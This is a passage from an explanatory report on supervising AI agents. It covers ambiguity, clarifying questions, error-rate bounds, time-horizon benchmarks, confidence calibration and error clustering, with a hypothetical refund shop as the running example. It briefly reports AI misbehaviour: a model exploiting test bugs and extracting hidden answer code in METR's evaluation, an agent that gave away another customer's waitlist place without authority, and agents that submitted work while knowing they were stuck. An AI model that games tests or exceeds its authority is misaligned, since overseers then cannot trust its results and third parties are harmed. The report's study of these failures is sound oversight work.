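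Changes of meaning are harder to catch, because the request still looks valid. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a fix on 400 queries after changes to the tools, including a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The fix reduced wrong choices of tool by 14 to 16 percentage points but wrong values by less than one. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. If the shop's payment tool switched from dollars to cents, the agent could enter "40" as usual, and the customer would receive 40 cents instead of $40. Nothing in the wording of the complaint would show that the tool had changed, so the shop has to track changes to its policies, tools and units directly and treat the affected tasks as new.

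### When the task is new to the reviewer

People may trust an agent more when they know less about the task. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. One, describing work with an unfamiliar code library, said, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A third gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the results were similar.

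The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews show that some experienced people behave this way, but not how often they do or how many errors get through as a result.

Trusting the agent can be reasonable. Go is a widely used language, so the agent had probably learned far more about it than the developer had. But when the developer relies on that trust, the review adds little protection, even though a person is on record as having checked every line. The danger is greater with a company's internal library, which may be new to both the agent and the reviewer.

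Review is therefore likely to be weakest where novelty makes it most necessary. Suppose the agent gets 2% of familiar refunds wrong, and the clerk's catch rate, the share of errors she stops, is 80%. Out of 1,000 refunds, 20 are wrong and 4 of the errors get past her. Now suppose that the agent gets 10% of a new kind of refund wrong, and she catches only 30% of those errors. Out of 1,000, 100 are wrong and 70 get past her. The agent makes five times as many errors, but more than 17 times as many get through. (These figures are invented.)

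A second reviewer who knows the subject can catch more errors. If an expert caught 80 of the 100 errors in the new refunds, 20 would get through instead of 70. A second agent is a weaker substitute, because two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake.

If no expert is available, the shop can split the task into smaller parts, as the developers in the interviews did with work they wanted to test piece by piece. For the customer who cites Polish law, the agent could collect the order details and draft a reply saying the shop is looking into the complaint. The clerk can judge both, and the legal question can wait for a lawyer. This approach can miss errors in how the parts fit together. Some developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but someone who doesn't know the subject may not know what to test. If an error would be serious and the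 shop can neither find an expert nor make the task smaller, the agent should not take the action.

### Why a new model version makes old tasks partly new

Test results and logs apply to the version of the agent that produced them. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) compared a model before and after further training on 1,116 tasks. The new version completed 441 tasks that the old one had failed, but failed 78 that the old one had completed. Overall success rose by about 33 percentage points, but a company that depended on those 78 tasks would have been worse off. Each version tried each task only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

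Performance can also change when the model stays the same. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 improved when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that retained the model's reasoning and one that condensed long conversations. An agent's saved procedures can go out of date. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents while tools were replaced, split and merged over six versions. Saving procedures from earlier tasks helped at first, but the benefit did not reliably last as the tools changed.

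Before an update, the shop can run the old and new versions several times on the same set of reviewed cases. A person should then examine every case that the old version usually got right and the new one usually gets wrong, not just compare averages. Until someone has done this, the affected classes of action need closer oversight, though the shop may not have to rebuild all its trust in the agent from scratch.

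Someone also has to notice when an update happens. At PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, the team that built a report-drafting agent monitors model changes and manages updates through a formal process, so users do not have to. Without this, users might see the same screen as the day before and have no reason to check more carefully.

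## Finding out whether the task is ambiguous

A familiar task can still be ambiguous. The refund agent may have handled thousands of complaints about broken kettles and still not know whether "please sort this out" means a refund or a new kettle. But if the kettle is out of stock and the shop can offer only a refund, the agent has no reason to ask.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

Who can settle an ambiguity depends on what is unclear:

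- The goal: the agent does not know whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. The customer can say.
- The instructions: the returns policy allows refunds for 30 days, but the product page promises 60. Someone responsible for the policy has to decide which takes priority.
- The authority to act: a customer wants the refund sent to a friend's card. The request is clear, and asking the customer to confirm it would not help. An employee who can approve such payments has to decide.
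- The state of the world: the payment tool stops responding, so the agent cannot tell whether the customer has received the money. The agent can look up the payment before it involves a person.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, recommend a different response to each kind of gap. If a detail is missing, the agent should ask for it by name. If approval is missing, the agent should state exactly what it is about to do and wait for consent. If the agent cannot confirm a fact, it should run one limited check and hand the task to a person if the answer is still unclear. In the payment example, this prevents the agent from trying again and paying twice.

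When the goal is clear, it is easy to overlook what the agent has authority to do. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, described an AI agent that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The agent also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Its user had not approved this and had no authority to give away someone else's place.

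### Telling ambiguity from lack of skill

A human can often settle an ambiguity with one answer, but an answer does not help an agent that cannot do the task. One way to tell whether ambiguity or inability is causing a failure is to give the agent complete information and see whether it still fails.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps agents to ask questions when a request is incomplete. It used 100 programming tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and let each agent question a simulated client before starting work. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking anything, 49% after questioning the client, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Asking questions helped a lot, but the agent still failed a quarter of the tasks when it had the complete requirements. Those tasks need a person who can check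 or do the work.

Agents that could ask questions reached only 49%, compared with 75% for fully informed agents. They failed to ask some questions and misunderstood some answers. Even when the client had fully explained an initially hidden requirement, agents got it wrong 2.8% to 6.4% of the time across nine models. For an important task, it is therefore worth having the agent restate the answer before it acts.

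The shop can run a similar test on refunds that went wrong. A clerk adds the missing detail to each request and the agent tries again on a test copy of the system. If it now gets the refund right, the request was probably ambiguous. If it fails again, more questions are unlikely to help.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asked about everything would take up too much of the user's limited attention. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way to decide when to ask. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program can take the next step. The paper's example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing, and it chose the option with the highest expected utility, which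 is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

For an agent that already has a task, the comparison can be simpler. Let q be the probability that the agent has misread the request, C the cost of acting on the wrong reading, and c the cost of interrupting someone. Acting at once costs qC on average. Asking costs c, if the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

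qC > c.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure what "clean up the old files" means, and a question costs $5 of someone's time. If a wrong reading would cause $20 of rework, the expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × $20 = $2, so the agent should proceed. If a wrong reading would destroy records worth $2,000, the expected loss is $200, so it should ask. The agent should ask if it is less than 75% sure in the first case, or less than 99.75% sure in the second.

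An agent should consider doing nothing when nobody has requested the action. Suppose the refund agent could book a courier to collect a broken kettle. The booking is worth $10 if the customer wants it and costs $10 if not, and asking costs $2. If p is the probability that the customer wants a courier, booking at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), asking first is worth 10p − 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent should do nothing if p is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and book if it is above 80%. If a question cost more than $5, asking would never be the best choice. Horvitz notes that designers or users can also set such thresholds directly, without estimating every cost.

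He also recommends doing less when the goal is uncertain. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing. The file agent could move the old files to an archive instead of deleting them. If that reduced the cost of fixing a mistake from $2,000 to $20, the agent could proceed without asking.

The rule works only if the estimates used in it are accurate. An agent that is 99.9% confident but right only 90% of the time would estimate the expected loss from deleting the records at $2, and delete them. The estimated cost of a wrong reading should also include harm to other people, such as the gym customer who lost a place in the queue. And one answer may apply to many tasks. If the same request to clean up files arrives every month, and nobody would otherwise notice the agent's mistake, asking is justified even in the $20 case. Each month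 without an answer has an expected cost of $2, so by the third month the total exceeds the $5 cost of asking.

### Whether agents notice what they don't know

An agent can apply the rule only if it realises that the task has a second reading, and in early tests many did not. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had an AI model shorten the descriptions of 500 real software problems, removing details such as error messages. The agents could ask questions of a simulated user who had the full description, but they almost never did unless their instructions encouraged it.

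The researchers then gave the agents either the full or the shortened description and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. With strong encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 18% of the shortened descriptions and asked unnecessary questions for 3% of the full ones. With moderate encouragement, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask for only 9% of the shortened descriptions but asked unnecessarily for 24% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions at any level of encouragement.

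Neither kind of error is rare enough to ignore at scale. Suppose 300 of the shop's 3,000 daily requests are ambiguous. With Claude Sonnet 4's error rates, an agent would ask 327 questions a day and miss 54 ambiguous requests. With Claude Sonnet 3.5's, it would ask 921 questions and miss 27. At $5 each, the extra 594 questions would cost $2,970, or $110 for each additional ambiguous request caught. They would be worth asking only if missing an ambiguous request costs the shop more than that on average. (Error rates for refunds could be quite different from those for software.)

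Newer models also missed many gaps that were harder to see. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, most of which came to light only during the work. One task asked about "quick" pit stops in motor racing without defining "quick". A simulated human supplied the missing information only if the agent asked a relevant question.

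| Model | Database tasks completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

Models did worse on the programming tasks, where none asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps. The researchers chose gaps that an agent had to fill to succeed and could not fill by guessing, whereas in ordinary work a guess is often right. The experiment also suggests that agents don't always act on the problems they notice. In 45% of what the researchers classed as Claude's alignment failures, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

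Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions by rewarding relevant ones and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The trained model also completed more tasks. Training on database tasks helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

Agents should be most willing to stop when a mistake would do lasting harm, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found little sign that they are. They built 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version in which the agent should act and another in which a single change meant that it should refuse or ask. An agent scored only if it handled both versions correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. When stopping was correct, agents stopped in 58.5% of tasks that required changing something and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report.

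Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average score of 28%. In one such task, a file's details gave its version as 2024, while the official register gave it as 2025. Some agents noticed a problem only after acting. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

Clarifying questions help less when an agent asks them late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at set points during the work. On one group of tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time when they received the missing information 10% of the way through. That fell to 50% when they received it 30% of the way through, and to 39% at 70%, about the same as when they never received it. Missing details about which data to use still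 helped until about halfway. The samples were small, but the difference makes sense because almost every step depends on the goal, while only some depend on a particular piece of data.

When Gulati and colleagues let agents choose when to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal.

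GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the experiment by Li and colleagues, completed 67% of the tasks, so clarification remained difficult in October 2026. All the agents in that experiment had instructions to clarify important details, so the result does not show how often they would ask unprompted. None of the five experiments had real people answering the agents' questions, and real customers may take days to reply or not know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the better agents searched the available files first, asked only about what they could not find, and phrased their questions so that the user could answer them.

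### How often agents stop to ask in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study included 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked a question in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or a person interrupts it.

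Only some of the agent's stops were about ambiguity. Claude, the agent, also classified the stops. It attributed 35% to offering the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gathering test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to vague or incomplete requests, 12% to missing passwords or other access, and 11% to seeking approval.

Anthropic takes the results as evidence that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study also counts the questions Claude asked but not those it should have asked. In 32% of the interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and an earlier question might have prevented some of these interruptions.

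### Who should detect the ambiguity

Cyber agencies from several governments, including ASD, advise that designers, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also want policy to define which actions are high-impact, because an agent can misjudge a request or be misled by a message that makes a dangerous action look routine. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose writing human checkpoints into an application's specification, so that control does not depend on the agent's self-restraint.

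Designers make these decisions before the unclear case arises. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the request for each database task, it asked questions about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. A designer who had only the request would probably have missed many of the same gaps. Anthropic therefore recommends training agents to recognise their own uncertainty, alongside outside controls such as restricted permissions. It opposes rules that require approval for every action.

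Much of this disagreement goes away if designers use a different method to detect each kind of ambiguity. They can decide in advance who may approve a payment, but they cannot list every way a customer's message might be unclear.

| Method | Where it works best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed triggers: the software requires approval for listed actions | Unclear authority, such as payments or changes to other people's records | Misses unclear cases outside the list and interrupts clear ones inside it |
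| Plan review: a person reads the agent's plan before work starts | Unclear goals and conflicts visible in the instructions | Misses gaps that appear during the work, or approves a plan too vague to reveal a misreading |
| Agent-initiated questions | Gaps that only the agent encounters | The agent may not notice the gap, or may ask too late or too often |

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested software that applies fixed checks on 120 simulated tasks in which the agent should have paused and 24 in which it had everything it needed to proceed. The software checked for missing details, tried to confirm uncertain facts, and used a separate AI model to judge whether the user had approved the action. Across seven models, it stopped 87.5% to 90.8% of the tasks that called for a pause and let through at least 75% of the others.

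Instructing the agents to be careful worked less well. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 safe tasks without such instructions and only one with them, even though the user had explicitly approved the actions. With the software checks, it completed 22. But the researchers wrote the test cases around the same gaps their software looked for, so the software might catch fewer problems elsewhere. They also acknowledge that writing rules for hundreds of tools would be a lot of work. And a check for missing details cannot catch a wrong guess. If the agent wrongly decides that "old" means "last opened before 2024", its delete command still contains every required detail and passes the check.

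Plan review can catch that guess if the plan is specific. "Delete the old files" only repeats the request, whereas "permanently delete 312 files last opened before 2024, including 40 invoices" shows the reviewer how the agent interpreted it. Gulati and colleagues' results suggest that this is the best time to correct an unclear goal. But a reviewer may approve even a specific plan without reading it closely, and a plan can't mention a conflict the agent hasn't found yet.

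A product can use all three methods. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry lists permission requests, a planning mode and questions as needed. For the file agent, the software could block permanent deletion until someone approves it, and a person could review the list of files before work starts. The agent would still need to stop and ask if it opened a listed folder and found a note saying "keep for the auditors".

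Before relying on the agent to ask, the organisation can test it with pairs of cases like those of Liu and colleagues. The shop could take 100 past refund requests that were clear and write a second version of each with one detail missing or contradictory. The number of altered requests that the agent processes without asking shows how often it misses an ambiguity, and the number of originals it asks about shows how often it interrupts people unnecessarily. If it misses many ambiguities, the shop should not rely on the agent to ask before making an expensive mistake.

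## Estimating how uncertain the agent's reliability is

A test on 100 past requests gives the shop only an estimate of the agent's error rate. An agent that gets all 100 right may still make mistakes, but rarely enough that none appeared in the test. Before the shop decides how closely to watch the agent, it needs to know how far the true error rate could be from the measured one.

### A low success rate and an unknown one

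Suppose the shop is considering two agents. Clerks have reviewed 2,000 refunds by Agent A and found 200 errors, so its true error rate is probably between 9% and 11%. They have reviewed only 20 refunds by Agent B and found no errors. Agent B's true error rate could be close to zero, but it could also be higher than Agent A's.

Both agents need closer oversight, but for different lengths of time. Reviewing another 2,000 refunds by Agent A would only confirm that it gets about one in ten wrong, so the shop has to keep checking its work until someone improves it or gives it an easier job. Each review of Agent B's work adds evidence about its reliability, so the shop can plan to reconsider the closer oversight after a set number of cases.

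To find that number, let p be the agent's error rate. If the cases are independent, the probability of getting n in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean cases, the shop can say that the error rate is below 1%. Strictly, this means that an agent with an error rate of 1% or more would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

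| Correct cases in a row | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at 150 reviews a day | Time needed if only 3 such cases arrive a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 40 minutes | A week |
| 300 | 1% | 2 days | 100 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 days | Almost 3 years |

Closer oversight could therefore be quite short for ordinary refunds, but it could take months for gift-card refunds, even if the agent never makes a mistake. Mistakes make the test longer. To support an error rate below 1%, the shop needs about 475 cases if one of them is wrong and about 630 if two are.

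The formula assumes that the clerk notices every error. If she notices only 80%, 300 apparently clean cases support an upper bound of 1.25% on the error rate. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 refunds came from 30 product recalls with ten customers each, and the agent treated everyone in a recall the same way. The shop then has only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 10%.

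### How small error rates add up over a long task

An agent's error rate per task can be much higher than its error rate per step. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, a task with n steps has no errors with probability sⁿ. A refund with five steps, each 99% reliable, is completed without errors 95% of the time. For a task with 100 such steps, that falls to 37%. Raising it back to 95% would require each step to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

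This estimate is too pessimistic if the agent notices and repairs some of its mistakes. If it repaired half of them, the chance of a run with no lasting errors would rise from 37% to 61%. Steps are also rarely independent, because an early mistake can cause later ones. The shop should therefore test complete tasks instead of multiplying the success rates of single steps. The formula mainly helps explain why an agent that does well on short jobs may fail at long ones.

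### What an average hides

A success rate counts every error equally. Suppose the refund agent gets 1% of requests wrong, nearly always by a few dollars, but once in 10,000 requests it sends a customer someone else's bank details. A test of 300 cases has a 97% chance of missing the leak. At 3,000 requests a day, the shop would have a leak about every three days. The shop would need 30,000 randomly chosen cases without a leak to show that leaks are rarer than one in 10,000. It is more practical to write test cases designed to provoke a leak, or to remove the agent's access to bank details.

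Averages also hide differences between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well coding agents do the company's own research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A company that applied the 46% figure to every task would watch the training-run checks too closely and the inference code not closely enough.

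### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. Length means the time a human expert needs, not how long the agent works. METR usually runs each task six times and fits a curve that can be written as

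P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human's time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

The time horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that b is about 0.8, which would put the 99% horizon at around 30 seconds on the same curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

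Extending the curve that far is doubtful for another reason. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming METR's curve. Tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 30-minute horizon to a five-hour one is therefore a much bigger improvement than going from three minutes to 30.

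Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If GPT-5's ratio between the two still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about seven hours.

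Time horizon estimates for individual models are rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and the times humans take to complete them were more often guessed than measured. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

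### Why benchmark scores may not carry over

The shop can't conclude from these horizons that the agent will handle refunds well, even though a clerk needs only two minutes to check a refund, far less than any of them. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

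The same problem appears in more recent work. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

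Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used Epoch's index to estimate each model's 80% horizon on METR's tasks and compared it with success on internal work at OpenAI and Google. The estimated benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the horizons on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from another index. He also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look less reliable than they are. But even if the true ratios were a tenth as large, a company that relied on the benchmark would give its agents tasks more than three times as long as those they could complete 80% of the time.

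Agents can also score well by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited bugs in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. The horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

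### Testing the agent on the shop's own tasks

Testing the agent on a random sample of the shop's past requests, including the awkward ones, would give better evidence. A competent clerk would first check the right answer to each request. The agent would then handle the requests in a test copy of the system with the original decisions removed, because an agent that can see what the shop originally paid may simply repeat it.

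Even thorough advance testing has limits. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that nobody can list all the ways an agent might act, because it is meant to handle situations without step-by-step instructions. They add that most organisations cannot afford to test multi-step behaviour comprehensively. The shop should therefore keep auditing a random sample of live refunds and add the results to its estimate.

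Running the same cases several times shows how consistent the agent is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it takes similar steps, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Variation in the steps matters even when the result is right, because it makes the agent's work harder to audit and may lead to new kinds of failure.

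Two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently across repeated runs. METR found that on tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once but only four reliably.

Which requests a clerk should review depends on whether the agent makes the same errors each time. Suppose the agent gets 10 of 100 test requests wrong. If it fails the same ten in every run, the shop can look for what they have in common and send similar requests to a clerk. If it fails a different ten each time, no rule based on the type of request will find them. The shop could instead run the agent twice on each request, before any money moves, and have a clerk review the cases where the answers differ.

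This misses any mistake that the agent makes both times. Repeated runs also add little to the 3/n calculation. Thirty clean runs on each of ten requests make 300 runs, but they show how the agent handles only ten requests.

### Asking the agent how confident it is

An agent can also estimate its own chance of success on each task. These estimates are calibrated if they match the results, so that the agent completes about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. To be useful for deciding which tasks a human should check, the estimates must also tend to be higher for tasks the agent completes than for tasks it fails. An agent that completes 35% of its tasks and always answers "35%" is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help a reviewer choose which tasks to check.

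*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both qualities on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, the model that wrote the code also estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. In another version, the researchers told the model to look for bugs before giving its final estimate.

The table's last three columns show how well the estimates separated successes from failures. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

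| Model | Tasks completed | Average estimate afterwards | Separation before | Separation afterwards | Separation after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and their estimates were only slightly better than chance at identifying failures. Seeing the finished code seemed to make the estimates less informative, perhaps because the code looked plausible even when it was wrong. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences between columns could be due to chance.

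Estimates made during the work were not much better. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs, but it fell by similar amounts whether the run went on to succeed or fail. A supervisor who stepped in whenever Claude became less confident would have interrupted almost every run.

Asking the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. The average gap between estimates and results shrank from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude and from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A statistical correction based on GPT-5.2-Codex's past results reduced its gap much further, to 0.01. But such a correction only rescales the estimates and leaves the tasks in the same order, so it doesn't help a reviewer find the failures.

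Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues that also found overconfidence in every model it tested on programming tasks. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident because the results are noisy.

Researchers are trying to train agents to give better estimates of their chance of success. One method penalises the squared difference between the estimate and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The penalty for an estimate of 90% is 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so the agent minimises its average penalty by giving its true chance of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind trained confidence in single answers, and tries to extend the training to whole tasks. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026),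 in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, leave the agent unchanged and train a separate, simple model to predict success from signals collected throughout a run.

Kaddour and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may be better at this. The shop can find out by recording the agent's estimate for each refund in its test sample and comparing the estimates with the results.

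### Sending low-confidence cases to a human

If the estimates are informative, the shop can let the agent handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a clerk. Engineers call this the "reject option". C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The system should reject a case when the probability that its best answer is right is below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. This is the same comparison as in the rule for when an agent should ask a question. If a review costs the shop a fortieth as much as an error, the threshold is 97.5%. With a higher threshold, fewer errors get through but people have more cases to review.

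Like the rule for questions, this one works only if the probabilities are right. Suppose 1,000 refunds include 50 errors, and 200 refunds fall below the threshold. If the agent's confidence is a good guide, those 200 might include 40 of the errors, so the clerk would see most of the errors by reading a fifth of the cases. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, they would include about ten, the same as a random sample. Before starting its tasks, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, so most of its tasks must have been above a threshold of 97.5%, even though it failed 78% of them.

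The shop should also review a random sample of the cases above the threshold. Otherwise it won't know how often the agent is confident but wrong. If a clerk finds no errors in 300 sampled cases, the 3/n bound applies, and the error rate among confident cases is probably below 1%.

### When one error makes another more likely

Errors often come in clusters, but everything above treats them as evenly spread. A coding agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, then be misled again by the confusing output from that edit. At the same average error rate, clustering means more runs with no errors and more runs with several.

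Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, asked whether an agent's recent errors help predict its next one. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model originally developed for events that trigger further events. In its simplest form, the expected rate of errors at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the background rate, each tᵢ is the time of an earlier error, and φ is the extra risk that the error leaves behind, which fades with time. Yan and colleagues compared this with a model that had the same background information but ignored earlier errors.

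The data came from two existing datasets, AgentLogs and ODCV-Bench. AgentLogs records coding agents working on real projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its errors were invalid actions and false claims about the project. In one session, an agent tried to open a file in the wrong place, and about three minutes later it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. ODCV-Bench records 12 models doing multi-step tasks with conflicting goals. Its errors were technical failures, such as leaving out a required part of a command.

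| | AgentLogs | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 163 sessions, 161 errors | 950 runs, 270 errors |
| Data for testing predictions | 78 sessions, 52 errors | Every run, in five rotating groups |
| Gain from knowing earlier errors | 10.0 nats (3.0 to 17.6) | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (1.9 to 7.0) |
| Equivalent gain per error | About 21% | About 15% |

The ranges are 90% intervals. A gain of one nat means that the model gave about 2.7 times as much probability to what actually happened. Divided by the number of errors in each test, the gains amount to 15% to 21% more probability per error for the model with a memory, which is a modest improvement. A supervisor who knew about earlier errors would have a better idea of when to pay attention, but still could not predict most errors.

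The 270 ODCV-Bench errors were concentrated in 159 of the 950 runs. If they had been scattered at random over runs of equal length, about 235 runs would have had at least one. Some models and tasks produce more errors than others, so this alone doesn't show that errors cause further errors. Yan and colleagues adjusted for the model, the task and the stage of the run, and earlier errors still helped predict later ones. They acknowledge that hidden differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern.

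The evidence from AgentLogs is weaker. Only 23 of the 52 errors in the test followed another error in the same session. The labels are provisional, and Yan and colleagues left out sessions they could not label completely. They had also explored the data before choosing the final test. In an earlier, smaller test, the gain for predicting both the time and type of errors was 5.8 nats, with a 95% interval that included zero. In the larger test, knowing earlier errors made predictions slightly worse for one of the five projects.

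Other experiments support the idea that errors can cause more errors. Yan and colleagues cite one by Sinha and colleagues in which inserting mistakes into a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate. Larger models had the same problem, but versions that reasoned at length before answering did not. Errors may cluster less in some newer agents, so an organisation should check its own logs for clustering.

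### When a human should take over and hand back

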